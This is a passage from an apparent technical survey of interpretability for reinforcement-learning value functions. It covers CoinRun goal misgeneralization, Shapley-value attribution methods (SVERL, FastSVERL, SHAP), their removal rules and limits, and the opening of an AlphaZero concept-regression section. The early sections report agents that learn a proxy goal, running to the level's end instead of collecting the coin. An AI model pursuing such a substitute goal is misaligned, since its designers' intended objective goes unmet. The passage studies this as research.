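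They also made the end wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

When the agent has already run past the coin, the critic's estimate at the end wall is wrong, because an agent that keeps moving right will earn no reward. The estimate also doesn't respond to a coin in the middle of a level, but it is harder to judge whether this is an error. Under this agent's policy, such a coin should add only its reward weighted by the chance that the agent runs into it, discounted for time. If the agent will never jump for a coin on a high platform, an estimate that leaves the coin out may be correct.

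The network measured here is not the one Hilton and colleagues analysed. It has a different architecture and had a tenth of the training. But members of the same team also tested Hilton and colleagues' published network with the coin moved, and that agent ran past the coin too. When they applied the attribution interface to the altered levels, the coin generally no longer contributed positively to V̂. The coin direction may have become less active away from the wall, or the later layers may have given it less weight. The team had also recomputed the directions from the altered levels, so a weak coin direction could have dropped out of the display. The altered levels also came from a newer version of CoinRun without the velocity squares, so the coin's position was not the only change.

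Hilton and colleagues found that the coin contributed positively to V̂, and this may still accurately describe how their network computed V̂ in ordinary levels. It does not show that the agent values coins wherever they appear. That conclusion requires the coin to still raise V̂ when its surroundings change. If the claim is about the agent's goal, the actor must also go to the coin.

### Changing what the agent learns

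Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. Both results concern behaviour, and neither study reports whether the critic began to respond to the coin. Repeating the comparison with and without a coin on these agents would show whether more varied training also changes what drives the value estimate.

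Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training can lead agents to learn such substitutes when levels that distinguish the two goals are rare. With returns between 0 and 1, a policy that fails only in a fraction α of levels loses at most α on average, so training that stops within α of the best possible return may settle on it. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, distinguishing the goals in 2 per cent of levels was enough to prevent most of the error. The researchers propose minimizing regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, against an adversary that picks the levels where the shortfall is largest. In their grid-world tests, this was more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, though it still sometimes failed.

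In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on two goals in succession, and then had them choose between pairs of objects. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. A similar effect might explain why a critic that already relies on the end wall learns little about the coin, but Brown and Young measured choices, not value estimates. They also found that shape usually guided the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. It may therefore be hard to predict from the objects alone which correlate of reward an agent will learn.

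The method of naming directions may not work for every network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a network with the same number of convolutional layers as Hilton and colleagues', trained to collect three keys and a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels of activation. In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94 per cent of the time. In such a network, a direction labelled "blue key" would describe only part of what its channels do, and removing it could affect how the agent responds to every object.

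## Shapley values of a value function in small games

The CoinRun network is too large for anyone to know in advance what its value estimate should depend on. In a very small game, a researcher can list every state, calculate its exact value and check each feature's contribution by hand. Shapley values suit such games because computing them requires the value estimate with every possible subset of the features hidden. Their definition doesn't specify how to hide a feature, and that choice affects whether the result describes the critic's computation or only a pattern in the states the agent visits.

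### The formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. A *coalitional game* has a set F of players and a *characteristic function* v, which gives the payoff v(C) that any group C of players would get. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum covers every group C that does not contain i. The second bracket is what player i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i, so φᵢ is the average over orders described in the first section. For two players the formula reduces to

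φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do, so each party's Shapley value is ⅓.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to v(F) − v(∅).
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in those games.
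- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues remark that it does. Splitting the total equally among the players satisfies those three axioms but still gives a share to a player who adds nothing. This error doesn't affect their results, because they require all four axioms.

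In an explanation of a value estimate, the players are the features of the state s, and the value of the full feature set, v(F), is the critic's output V̂(s). Once v is fixed, the axioms determine how to divide V̂(s) − v(∅) among the features. But v(C) has to be defined separately when some features are hidden, because the axioms don't specify it and the critic needs a complete input.

### Separate games for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

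Beechey, Smith and Şimşek proposed the SVERL framework in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended it in 2025. SVERL defines a different characteristic function for each of the three targets distinguished in the first section.

For behaviour, the payoff is the probability of an action a. When the agent knows only the features in C, its policy becomes an average over the states that share those features with s:

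π_C(a) = E[π(a|S) | S_C = s_C]

The average weights each state by how often the agent visits it. This is *conditional removal*, because the hidden features keep the same relation to the visible ones as in actual play.

For outcomes, the payoff is a return:

v_outcome(C) = the expected return from s if the agent follows π_C whenever it is in s, and its full policy π everywhere else

For predictions, it is an average of value estimates:

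v_prediction(C) = E[V̂(S) | S_C = s_C]

Hiding a feature can change the policy only in the outcome function. The agent may then take a different action in s, and the return reflects the consequences. The prediction function averages value estimates for an agent that still sees every feature, so hiding a feature affects only what an observer knows about the state. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all the guesses the observer could make at V̂(s), this average has the smallest mean squared error.

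The outcome function doesn't involve the critic, so an explanation of a value estimate has to use the prediction function, even though a user of the agent may care more about outcomes.

### Two small grids

The simplest example, Gridworld-A, has two columns and three rows. The agent starts in either square of the bottom row with equal probability. It receives a reward of -1 for each move and an additional +10 for reaching the top row. There is no discounting. The best action is North in every square, so the value is 8 in the bottom row (states 1 and 2) and 9 in the middle row (states 3 and 4). The agent visits all four states equally often.

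State 1 is the bottom left square, with x = 1 and y = 1:

| Features known | States that match | Average value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| x = 1 | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| y = 1 | 1, 2 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 |

The Shapley values are

φₓ = ½(8.5 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8) = 0

φᵧ = ½(8 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8.5) = −0.5

In the outcome game both coordinates get 0, because the agent moves North whatever it knows and its return from state 1 is always 8. The −0.5 is also correct, but it explains the value estimate, which is half a point below average in state 1 because the square is in the bottom row. Beechey and colleagues instead treat 0 as the intuitive answer and the −0.5 as a failure to capture it.

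The two games can also give the same feature Shapley values with different signs. In another grid from the same paper, the agent must move East from state 1 and then North three times, through states 2, 3 and 4, to reach the goal. State 1 has x = 1 and the others have x = 2, while states 1 and 2 share the bottom row. Half of all episodes start in state 1 and half in state 2, so the agent spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of the others. If it knows neither coordinate in state 1, it moves North with probability 6/7, hits a wall and has to try again, losing 1 from its return each time, so its expected return is 0. Knowing y raises this to 4, and knowing x raises it to 6, the same as knowing both. The outcome game therefore gives x a Shapley value of 4 and y a value of 2.

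The prediction game on this grid uses the same visiting frequencies, which give the four values 6, 7, 8 and 9 an average of 7.71. Knowing x = 1 lowers the average to 6, and knowing y = 1 lowers it to 6.67. That gives x a Shapley value of −1.19 and y a value of −0.52. The attribution to x is negative because x = 1 predicts a below-average return, even though the agent would do worse without the x coordinate.

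### Tic-tac-toe, Mastermind and Minesweeper

In the tic-tac-toe example from the first section, the agent plays X and must mark the bottom centre square to prevent a loss. A loss is worth −1 and a draw 0. If the agent can't see one of the two O's that form the threat, its averaged policy sometimes marks another square and loses, so the outcome game gives these two squares the largest values. The prediction game gives every square 0, because the value is the same in every state. If a trained critic instead gave this position 0.02 and averaged 0 over all visited positions, its Shapley values would add up to 0.02 and explain only the critic's error.

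Beechey and colleagues' version of Mastermind has a hidden code of two letters, each A or B, and allows three guesses. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1. After each guess, the agent learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. In the game they show, the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. The clue that one letter is in the right place narrows the code to AB or BA. This clue has a large positive Shapley value for behaviour and outcomes, because the agent needs it to choose a sensible second guess. Its Shapley value for predictions is large and negative, because a different clue could have led to a higher state value. With two codes left, the agent has an even chance of another wrong guess, so the state is worth −0.5. If the clue had been zero, only BB would have remained and the state would have been worth 0.

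Their Minesweeper board has 16 squares, two mines and about 175,000 possible states. This is close to the limit for exact calculation, because 16 features have 65,536 subsets. In both of the successive states they examine, the same square has the highest Shapley value for behaviour and for outcomes. The agent opens this square in the first state, and the number underneath is the only clue that determines where the second mine is. The prediction game gives positive values to opened squares and negative values to unopened ones, and doesn't single out that square in the same way. A board with more open squares usually leaves less doubt about where the mines are, so prediction attributions here mostly measure progress through the game, much as the inventory did for the critic in Crafter.

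The numbers in these examples fit what a player would expect, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Shapley value is easy to explain after seeing it, even when it belongs to another feature. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a taxi's y coordinate mattered much more to its performance than its x coordinate, and gave a plausible explanation involving pick-ups in the wrong place. In 2025, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' contributions. Their explanation was based on only some of the feature subsets that enter the average.

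They handled another puzzling result better, because they tested their explanation. In Minesweeper, unopened squares that contained mines had negative outcome values. They suspected that seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it, so they calculated the behaviour values, which were positive as expected.

### Direction and distance on a road sign

Except for the Minesweeper agent, which used Q-learning, the 2025 examples get their values from value iteration, an algorithm that calculates the best policy and its value for every state. Values calculated this way are known to be correct, and there is no trained network whose use of features needs explaining. With a trained critic, we again have to ask which features are drivers and which are correlates. The road-sign example from the first section is small enough to show how this happens.

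The vehicle passes two signs on its route. The first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, written (R, 10), and the second points left and gives 2 miles, written (L, 2). Each turn costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the values are 8 and 9. The vehicle is in each state half the time, and the average is 8.5. At the first sign, knowing either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the state and bring the estimate down to 8. Conditional removal gives each feature

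½(8 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8) = −0.25

Beechey and colleagues consider this sensible because the sign's direction indirectly conveys how far there is to go. The direction does convey this along the route, but that does not establish whether the critic uses it.

The following comparison extends their example and is not in either of their papers. It uses several hypothetical critics, each exactly right on the two signs that occur. The first uses only the distance and gives 8 for 10 miles and 9 for 2 miles. The second uses only the direction and gives 8 for a right arrow and 9 for a left arrow. The third starts from 8 and adds ½ for a left arrow and ½ for a distance of 2 miles. The critics differ on the two combinations that never occur, (R, 2) and (L, 10).

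*Marginal removal* hides a feature by drawing its value from the visited states without regard to the visible features. To hide the distance at the first sign, it keeps the right arrow and averages the estimates for (R, 10) and (R, 2). For the distance critic, these are 8 and 9, so knowing only the direction leaves the estimate at 8.5. Knowing only the distance gives 8. The Shapley values are then

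direction: ½(8.5 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8) = 0

distance: ½(8 − 8.5) + ½(8 − 8.5) = −0.5

The table shows the results at the first sign for the three critics and a fourth, erratic one. Each pair lists the Shapley value of direction first, then that of distance.

| Critic | Estimate for (R, 2) | Estimate for (L, 10) | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 9 | 8 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.5 |
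| Direction only | 8 | 9 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5, 0 |
| Both cues equally | 8.5 | 8.5 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Erratic | 29 | 8 | −0.25, −0.25 | 5, −5.5 |

Conditional removal can't tell these critics apart, because it uses only their estimates for the two visited signs, where they all agree. It gives the direction half the credit even when the critic ignores it, so a correlate looks exactly like a driver. Marginal removal does separate the critics, but all of the difference comes from signs the vehicle has never met. If a is the estimate for (R, 2) and b is the estimate for (L, 10), the marginal values are

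direction: (a − b)/4 − 0.25

distance: (b − a)/4 − 0.25

For a trained network, no reward has ever been used to correct a and b. In the erratic critic, one absurd estimate for an unseen sign produces attributions of 5 and −5.5 for a state whose estimate is only half a point below average. These attributions describe the function correctly, as did the very large gradients of the third critic in the running game, but we learn little from them about how the critic arrives at 8.

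Marginal removal can also give different critics the same Shapley values. Only the difference a − b enters the formula, so a critic that gave 20 for both unseen signs would get the same values as the one that weighs the cues equally. In a case this small, reporting a and b themselves is clearer than averaging them into a Shapley value.

### Arguments for conditional removal

Beechey and colleagues say their framework works with either removal rule, but they prefer conditional removal, mainly because marginal removal may combine features into something that is not a state. They argue that a change in the agent's output has no interpretation if nobody has defined what the agent should do for such a combination.

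The argument is strong for a Minesweeper board whose numbers contradict each other, but weaker for a sign that points right with 2 miles to go. Such a sign is ordinary and is only absent from this route, so a researcher could put one up, record V̂, and let the vehicle drive on to check the estimate. Conditional removal excludes both the board and the sign because it averages only over states that this policy visits.

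Their second reason is that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so truly ignored features are rare. They therefore consider the main attraction of marginal removal, that a feature the function ignores always gets 0, less useful than it sounds. But a feature that a network uses only slightly will often get a small marginal value, which is informative. Conditional removal could still give the same feature half the credit.

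Others defend conditional removal on practical grounds. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend it for risk management because marginal removal evaluates a model on inputs that never occur and can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated features. The erratic critic is an example of these problems.

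*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that accounts for both the model's output and the input's probability. One version multiplies the two, so impossible inputs contribute zero. This protects against the erratic critic but can't help identify the distance critic. Both unseen signs have probability zero, so the method discards the only two estimates that distinguish the distance critic from the others.

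### Arguments for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue the opposite from the theory of causation. They separate the real features of an object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Direction and distance may depend on each other in any number of ways in the world, but inside the computer the only causal relation that matters is that the inputs determine the output. To measure the effect of one input, a researcher sets it and lets the others keep their usual distribution. The expected output under this intervention is exactly the marginal average. Conditional removal instead gives the output expected after *observing* the input, which mixes the input's own effect with the effects of everything correlated with it.

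Their simplest example has the same structure as the road sign. The function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two inputs are always equal, with both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Conditional removal gives x₂, which f ignores, a Shapley value of x₁/2 − ¼, which is −0.25 when x₁ is 0. Marginal removal gives x₂ a Shapley value of 0.

This is consistent with nullity, because nullity applies to the game v, and under conditional removal the ignored input does add something to v by giving information about the other input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, therefore state a separate axiom, Dummy, which requires a feature to get 0 if the model's output never depends on it. Conditional removal fails this axiom. They also point out that Shapley's uniqueness proof doesn't determine which of the rules to use, because it applies only after someone has chosen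 the game.

They show how severe the problem can be in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used only three of ten features, but conditional removal gave nonzero values to the other seven. When they added a little noise to the data, all ten features got identical values, because any single feature then identified the patient. Whichever feature came first in the order accounted for the entire difference from the average, and the rest added nothing.

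The road sign is an example of this, since either cue identifies the state. The same would happen with any agent whose features are measurements that never repeat exactly, such as precise positions and velocities. Averaging over matching recorded states would then give every feature an equal share, whatever the critic computes. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions depended on how close the values had to be.

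### Choosing a rule by its purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither rule is right in general. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and, in that order, set up to ten of them to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when the Shapley values were computed with marginal removal. This is almost guaranteed when the score is linear. A feature's marginal Shapley value is then its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the score drops when the feature is set to its average.

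Their second test favoured conditional removal. Using data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. The aim in this test was to learn about the simulated biology through the model.

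Chen and colleagues found that conditional removal gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that didn't include it, because the index correlates with waist size and other features that the model did use. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such a result could lead people to accuse a model of using a sensitive attribute that isn't among its inputs, but Chen and colleagues suggest that it could help to detect a model that relies on the attribute indirectly.

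By this standard, conditional removal can be used to find which properties of a game are associated with high estimates. Finding what the critic's estimate depends on requires marginal removal or another intervention, and anyone using one should check what kind of inputs it creates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly recommends marginal removal for debugging and discovering mechanisms, on the assumption that the features can vary independently.

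A researcher can also report the values from both rules. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that unites them. In the road-sign example, the distance critic's conditional value for direction is −0.25, of which the critic itself contributes 0 and the link between direction and distance contributes −0.25. For distance, the critic contributes −0.5 and the link +0.25. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the choice between the rules as still debated and notes that the conditional averages are harder to estimate.

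### Whether earlier uses were incorrect

Before SVERL, several researchers had applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to agents that controlled systems such as power grids and traffic lights. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called such earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete". They objected that SHAP treats features as independent, that nobody had worked out what the resulting numbers mean, and that Shapley values of a value function have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent".

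Part of this criticism is right. The second grid is a counterexample to any study that concludes from the Shapley values of a value function that a feature helps the agent perform well, because the two kinds of attribution have opposite signs there. Some applications to policies are wrong in a more basic way, because they average the arbitrary numbers that label discrete actions. The average of actions 1 and 3 is then action 2, which the agent might never take.

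"No relation" is too strong, however, as one of their later examples shows. Attributions of a value estimate don't have to match behaviour, as in Gridworld-A, but in some games they match it perfectly. In the example, a dice game, the agent can re-roll either or both of two dice, and each round has an even chance of being the last. The agent wins 1 if the final total is at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 has a Shapley value of −0.22 in the prediction game and the 6 has a value of 0.23. In all 36 states, a die has a negative value exactly when the policy re-rolls it.

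The 2025 paper is less critical. It describes SHAP applied to a value function as the marginal version of its own prediction game, but warns against reading the result as an explanation of behaviour. On this view, the earlier calculations were a legitimate way to study the critic, and any mistake was in what people concluded from them.

SHAP's marginal averages may even be the better choice for finding what a critic's estimate depends on. Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's theory is based on conditional averages, and that its designers substituted marginal ones because they were easier to compute. They argue that marginal averages are the right quantity and that attempts to "improve" on them make the explanation worse. In the road-sign example, marginal averages show that the distance critic's estimate does not depend on the arrow. They also produce the erratic critic's 5 and −5.5, so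 a study that uses them on a trained network needs to report the network's outputs for the artificial states in the average.

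## Estimating Shapley values in large state spaces

The Minesweeper board in the previous section has 16 features, which form 65,536 subsets. Conditional removal requires averaging over states for each subset, so with about 175,000 states, an exact explanation of one position can take 11 billion terms. Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. An 84 × 84 pixel screen has 7,056 features, and its number of subsets is more than 2,000 digits long.

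A common shortcut is to sample subsets of features and average what each feature adds to them. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) decided against this in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* because the sampling has to be repeated for every new state and whenever the policy changes. Their method, FastSVERL, trains networks to output the attributions for any state directly.

### How FastSVERL explains a value estimate

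FastSVERL needs two networks to explain a critic. The first, the characteristic model, learns the payoff v(C) for every subset C of visible features. It receives a state in which a masking value that never occurs in the game replaces the hidden features, and it learns to predict the critic's estimate for the full state by minimizing

E[(V̂(s) − v̂(s,C))²]

over random subsets and the states that the agent visits. The model can't recover V̂(s) from part of a state. Its best guess is the average of V̂ over visited states that share the visible features, which is the payoff in the prediction game. In Gridworld-A, a model that sees only x = 1 meets estimates of 8 and 9 equally often and learns 8.5. Its loss for that subset stays at 0.25 however long it trains.

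The second network, the Shapley model, outputs a number φ̂ᵢ for each feature. Its training relies on an older result that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. The numbers for any group of features should add up, as nearly as possible, to what the group contributes:

E[(v̂(s,C) − v̂(s,∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(s))²], where the sum covers the features in C

Training samples very small and very large subsets most often. With 16 features, about 16 per cent of the sampled subsets contain a single feature and about 4 per cent contain eight. A final correction divides any shortfall or excess equally among the features' estimated Shapley values, so that these add up to V̂(s) − v(∅).

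The parliament from the previous section shows why the correction is necessary. One party alone has a payoff of 0, and any two have a payoff of 1. The best compromise gives each party 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The whole parliament has a payoff of 1, so the correction subtracts a third of the 0.2 excess from each party's share, which gives the correct Shapley value of ⅓.

Explaining behaviour takes the same two steps, with the probability of an action in place of V̂(s). Explaining outcomes requires an additional network. After learning the averaged policy π_C, FastSVERL trains this network by temporal-difference learning, on new or stored play, to estimate the payoffs of the outcome game. The Shapley model then learns from these estimates.

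Beechey and Şimşek prove that the models for predictions and behaviour would give exact results for every visited state if the networks were flexible enough and training were perfect. They have no such proof for outcomes, because deep reinforcement learning generally lacks one.

### Accuracy and cost

The researchers could check the attributions of value estimates against exact ones in three small domains: a gridworld with 7 states, a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, and a larger Mastermind with 15 features and over 100,000 states. They report low errors in all three. In the 53-state game, the mean squared error for outcomes also fell below 0.01. A Shapley model trained on an approximate characteristic model was less accurate than one trained on exact payoffs, because errors in the characteristic model carry over to the Shapley model.

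They then trained the models on three Mastermind games too large for exact calculation. The table gives the results for value estimates, averaged over ten runs.

| Features | States, at least | Updates, characteristic model | Updates, Shapley model | Final loss, Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.08 million | 0.60 million | 0.157 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.07 million | 0.59 million | 0.177 |
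| 36 | 280 billion | 0.99 million | 0.92 million | 0.170 |

The Shapley models for behaviour took 0.71 to 0.78 million updates and ended with losses between 0.001 and 0.002. The models for outcomes took 0.56 to 0.68 million updates and ended with losses between 0.16 and 0.76. The behaviour losses are in squared probabilities and the outcome losses are in squared rewards, so the smaller behaviour losses don't mean that FastSVERL explains behaviour better than outcomes.

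As Beechey and Şimşek point out, these losses don't measure accuracy. A Shapley model could fit the characteristic model perfectly and still reproduce all its errors. A loss well above zero is not evidence of failure either. In the parliament, the perfect solution misses the payoff of each single party by 0.4 and of each pair by 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.10. The table therefore shows that training converged, but not that the attributions are right.

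These games are also easier than their number of states suggests. The largest has 81 possible codes and allows six guesses. An agent that always plays its preferred move follows one path for each code, so it can visit at most 486 of the 280 billion states, and the averages cover only the states it visits. This may be why the number of updates hardly grew. In a separate test on increasingly large grids, the training needed to reach a fixed loss grew roughly as a power of the number of states but depended little on the number of features.

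The researchers did not record running times, so the amount of computation is known only in training updates. They also found a variant that requires less training because it drops the characteristic model. Whenever training the Shapley model requires a payoff, the variant picks one stored state that shares the visible features and uses the critic's estimate for that state. These single values are noisy but correct on average. In the 53-state game, the variant halved the total training for behaviour and avoided the characteristic model's errors, and the results for value estimates were similar.

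The variant needs other states that match. When features such as precise positions never repeat exactly, it has the same problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found in the diabetes data. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that continuous states are difficult and suggest learning a model of which states are likely. Their largest experiment has 36 features, so it is unknown whether the method works on a screen with thousands of pixels.

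Better estimates would not remove the main limitation of conditional removal. Even with perfect training, FastSVERL would give the same attributions to the distance critic and the direction critic from the road-sign example.

### Old data and a changing agent

The averages should cover the states that the current policy visits. When new play is expensive, FastSVERL reuses states from earlier in training and weights each one by

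π(s,a)/πₜ(s,a)

where a is the action the agent took in s, π is the current policy and πₜ is the policy at the time. In the 53-state game, the weights reduced the error for both predictions and behaviour, though fresh data worked better still. In the gridworld, the weights did harm until the researchers divided them by their sum within each batch.

The formula doesn't fully serve its purpose, because any state in which the old policy could take every action keeps its old weight on average, however often the current agent visits it. Suppose the old policy went left in some state with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7, and the current policy has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are 3 for left and 1/7 for right, and their average over the old policy's choices is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1. The improvement probably comes from something else, such as old policies that never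 took some of the actions.

FastSVERL can also train alongside the agent, so that the explanations keep up with a changing critic. In the 53-state game, with only one or two updates of the explanation networks per agent update, the error in the value attributions jumped when the agent suddenly improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low.

### SHAP in power-system control

The SHAP package can explain a trained network without training additional networks. In 2020 and 2021, Zhang and colleagues applied SHAP to an agent for emergency control of power systems, work that Beechey and Şimşek list among explanations of predictions. Most implementations of SHAP use marginal removal, which treats the input features as independent.

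In a power grid, this assumption is often false. A fault that pulls down the voltage at one point usually pulls down the voltages nearby. Replacing one of these readings with a value from normal operation creates a state in which one sensor looks healthy while its neighbours show a collapse. The critic's output for that state counts towards the sensor's importance, although training may never have corrected it. If the network's outputs for such mixed states are reasonable, the resulting ranking can help an engineer see which sensors the network uses. It is a poor guide to which part of the grid is in trouble, because the network may use one of several voltages that fall together and ignore the rest.

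### Attributing the gap between two actions

A high value estimate doesn't explain why the agent prefers one action to another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, therefore attribute the difference between the best action a\* and an alternative a:

ΔQ(s,a\*,a) = Q(s,a\*) − Q(s,a)

They call the results counterfactual Shapley values. A second version uses the difference in state value between the squares the two actions lead to, and a third averages the difference over all actions. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's share of the difference is its share of the first value minus its share of the second. Anything that raises both values equally cancels out, as in SARFA.

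The payoff for a subset C is the same difference, computed for an agent trained with only the features in C. This differs from both conditional and marginal removal, and it requires training a new agent for every subset, or 15 agents for a game with four features. The resulting Shapley values describe what an agent could learn from each feature, and the critic being explained is used only for the payoff of the full set.

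In the first of two gridworlds, the best move is always to the right. Three squares in the left column have the same value, 9, but ordinary Shapley values divide it differently for each. The row gets 3.2 and the column 5.8 for the first square, 4.3 and 4.8 for the second, and 5.5 and 3.5 for the third. The row appears more important for the third square, although it doesn't affect the best move. Comparing the best move with the next best gives the row 0 and the column 2 for the first two squares, as a reader would expect.

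For the third square, the paper reports −1.2 and 3.2. Shi and colleagues attribute these values to the different paths the moves open up, but they look like the result of a mistake in the table, which lists for the best move the Shapley values of the square directly above the one it leads to. With the correct square's values, the result is again 0 and 2.

The evidence from the other environments also consists of worked examples. These environments include FrozenLake, where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice, a simplified Minesweeper, and a pendulum with 11 levels of torque. In Taxi, when the passenger has arrived and the best action is to let them out, only the destination has a positive average share (0.2), so Shi and colleagues conclude that it is crucial to the decision. But the four shares add up to about −1.5, which doesn't fit the paper's own definition. The paper sets the payoff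 of the empty subset to 0, so the shares should add up to the average advantage of the best action, which can't be negative. The researchers also didn't test the attributions by changing features, or ask users whether the attributions helped.

### What attributions cannot say about a changed feature

People often read a positive attribution as a prediction that more of the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing. The theorem has three conditions:

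- The attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of baseline inputs.
- They are linear, so that adding functions together adds their attributions.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It must contain functions whose behaviour near the input can vary while changes elsewhere keep the attributions the same. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

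Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP are complete and linear. The theorem implies that no rule can use such attributions to decide reliably, across the whole class of models, whether a small change in a feature would raise the output. If a rule detects at least a fraction p of the cases where the output would rise, whatever the model, it can't guarantee a correct answer in more than a fraction 1 − p of the cases where the output would not rise, which is no better than random guessing.

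We can see how this happens with a critic whose only input is the distance to an enemy. The distance takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. The table gives the value estimates of two such critics.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second critic | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the enemy is at distance 3, completeness requires the attribution to be 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for both critics. Moving the enemy to distance 4 raises the first critic's estimate by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.1. Anyone who sees only the attribution has to predict the same change for both critics, and is wrong about at least one. The same ambiguity remains when a critic adds up separate functions of many features, because marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients attribute each function in this way.

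*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves the result for marginal removal and leaves the conditional form, which FastSVERL estimates, to future work. Conditional removal can have the same problem, though, because the two rules are identical when there is only one feature, and both critics again get 0.1.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often a trained critic's attributions would mislead. It also doesn't apply when the critic is known to be simple. If V̂ is linear, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its difference from its average, which reveals the direction of the effect unless the feature is at its average. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they are not complete. If we interpolate linearly between the points in the table, the gradient at distance 3 is 0.1 for the first critic and −0.1 for the second, which correctly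 describes the effect of a small move in each case.

The attribution of 0.1 still correctly measures how far the enemy's distance raises the estimate above its average. To find out what would happen if the enemy moved, a researcher can change the distance and run the critic again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what the explanation is for, since repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform many complex attribution methods.

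Answering some questions takes more than one evaluation. If each of the 36 features in the largest Mastermind game had four possible values, there would be 108 ways to change one feature and 5,670 ways to change two. A computer can check all of these for a single state, but not every combination of changes across all 36 features. Random trials can still find effects that are not too rare. If 5 per cent of the allowed changes push the estimate below some threshold, there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that none of 100 independent random trials will find such a change.

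Many of these changes would produce boards that cannot occur in the game, such as one whose clues rule out every code. These boards have no true return, so researchers can only check whether the critic responds correctly by using boards that can occur.

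## Regressing AlphaZero's chess evaluation onto human concepts

An attribution to single input features is of limited use to a chess player, who thinks about concepts such as material, mobility and king safety rather than the contents of each square. A value regression describes the value estimate in terms of such concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted these regressions to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. A 2021 preprint of the same title gives some of the timings differently.

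### AlphaZero's value estimate and Stockfish's concepts

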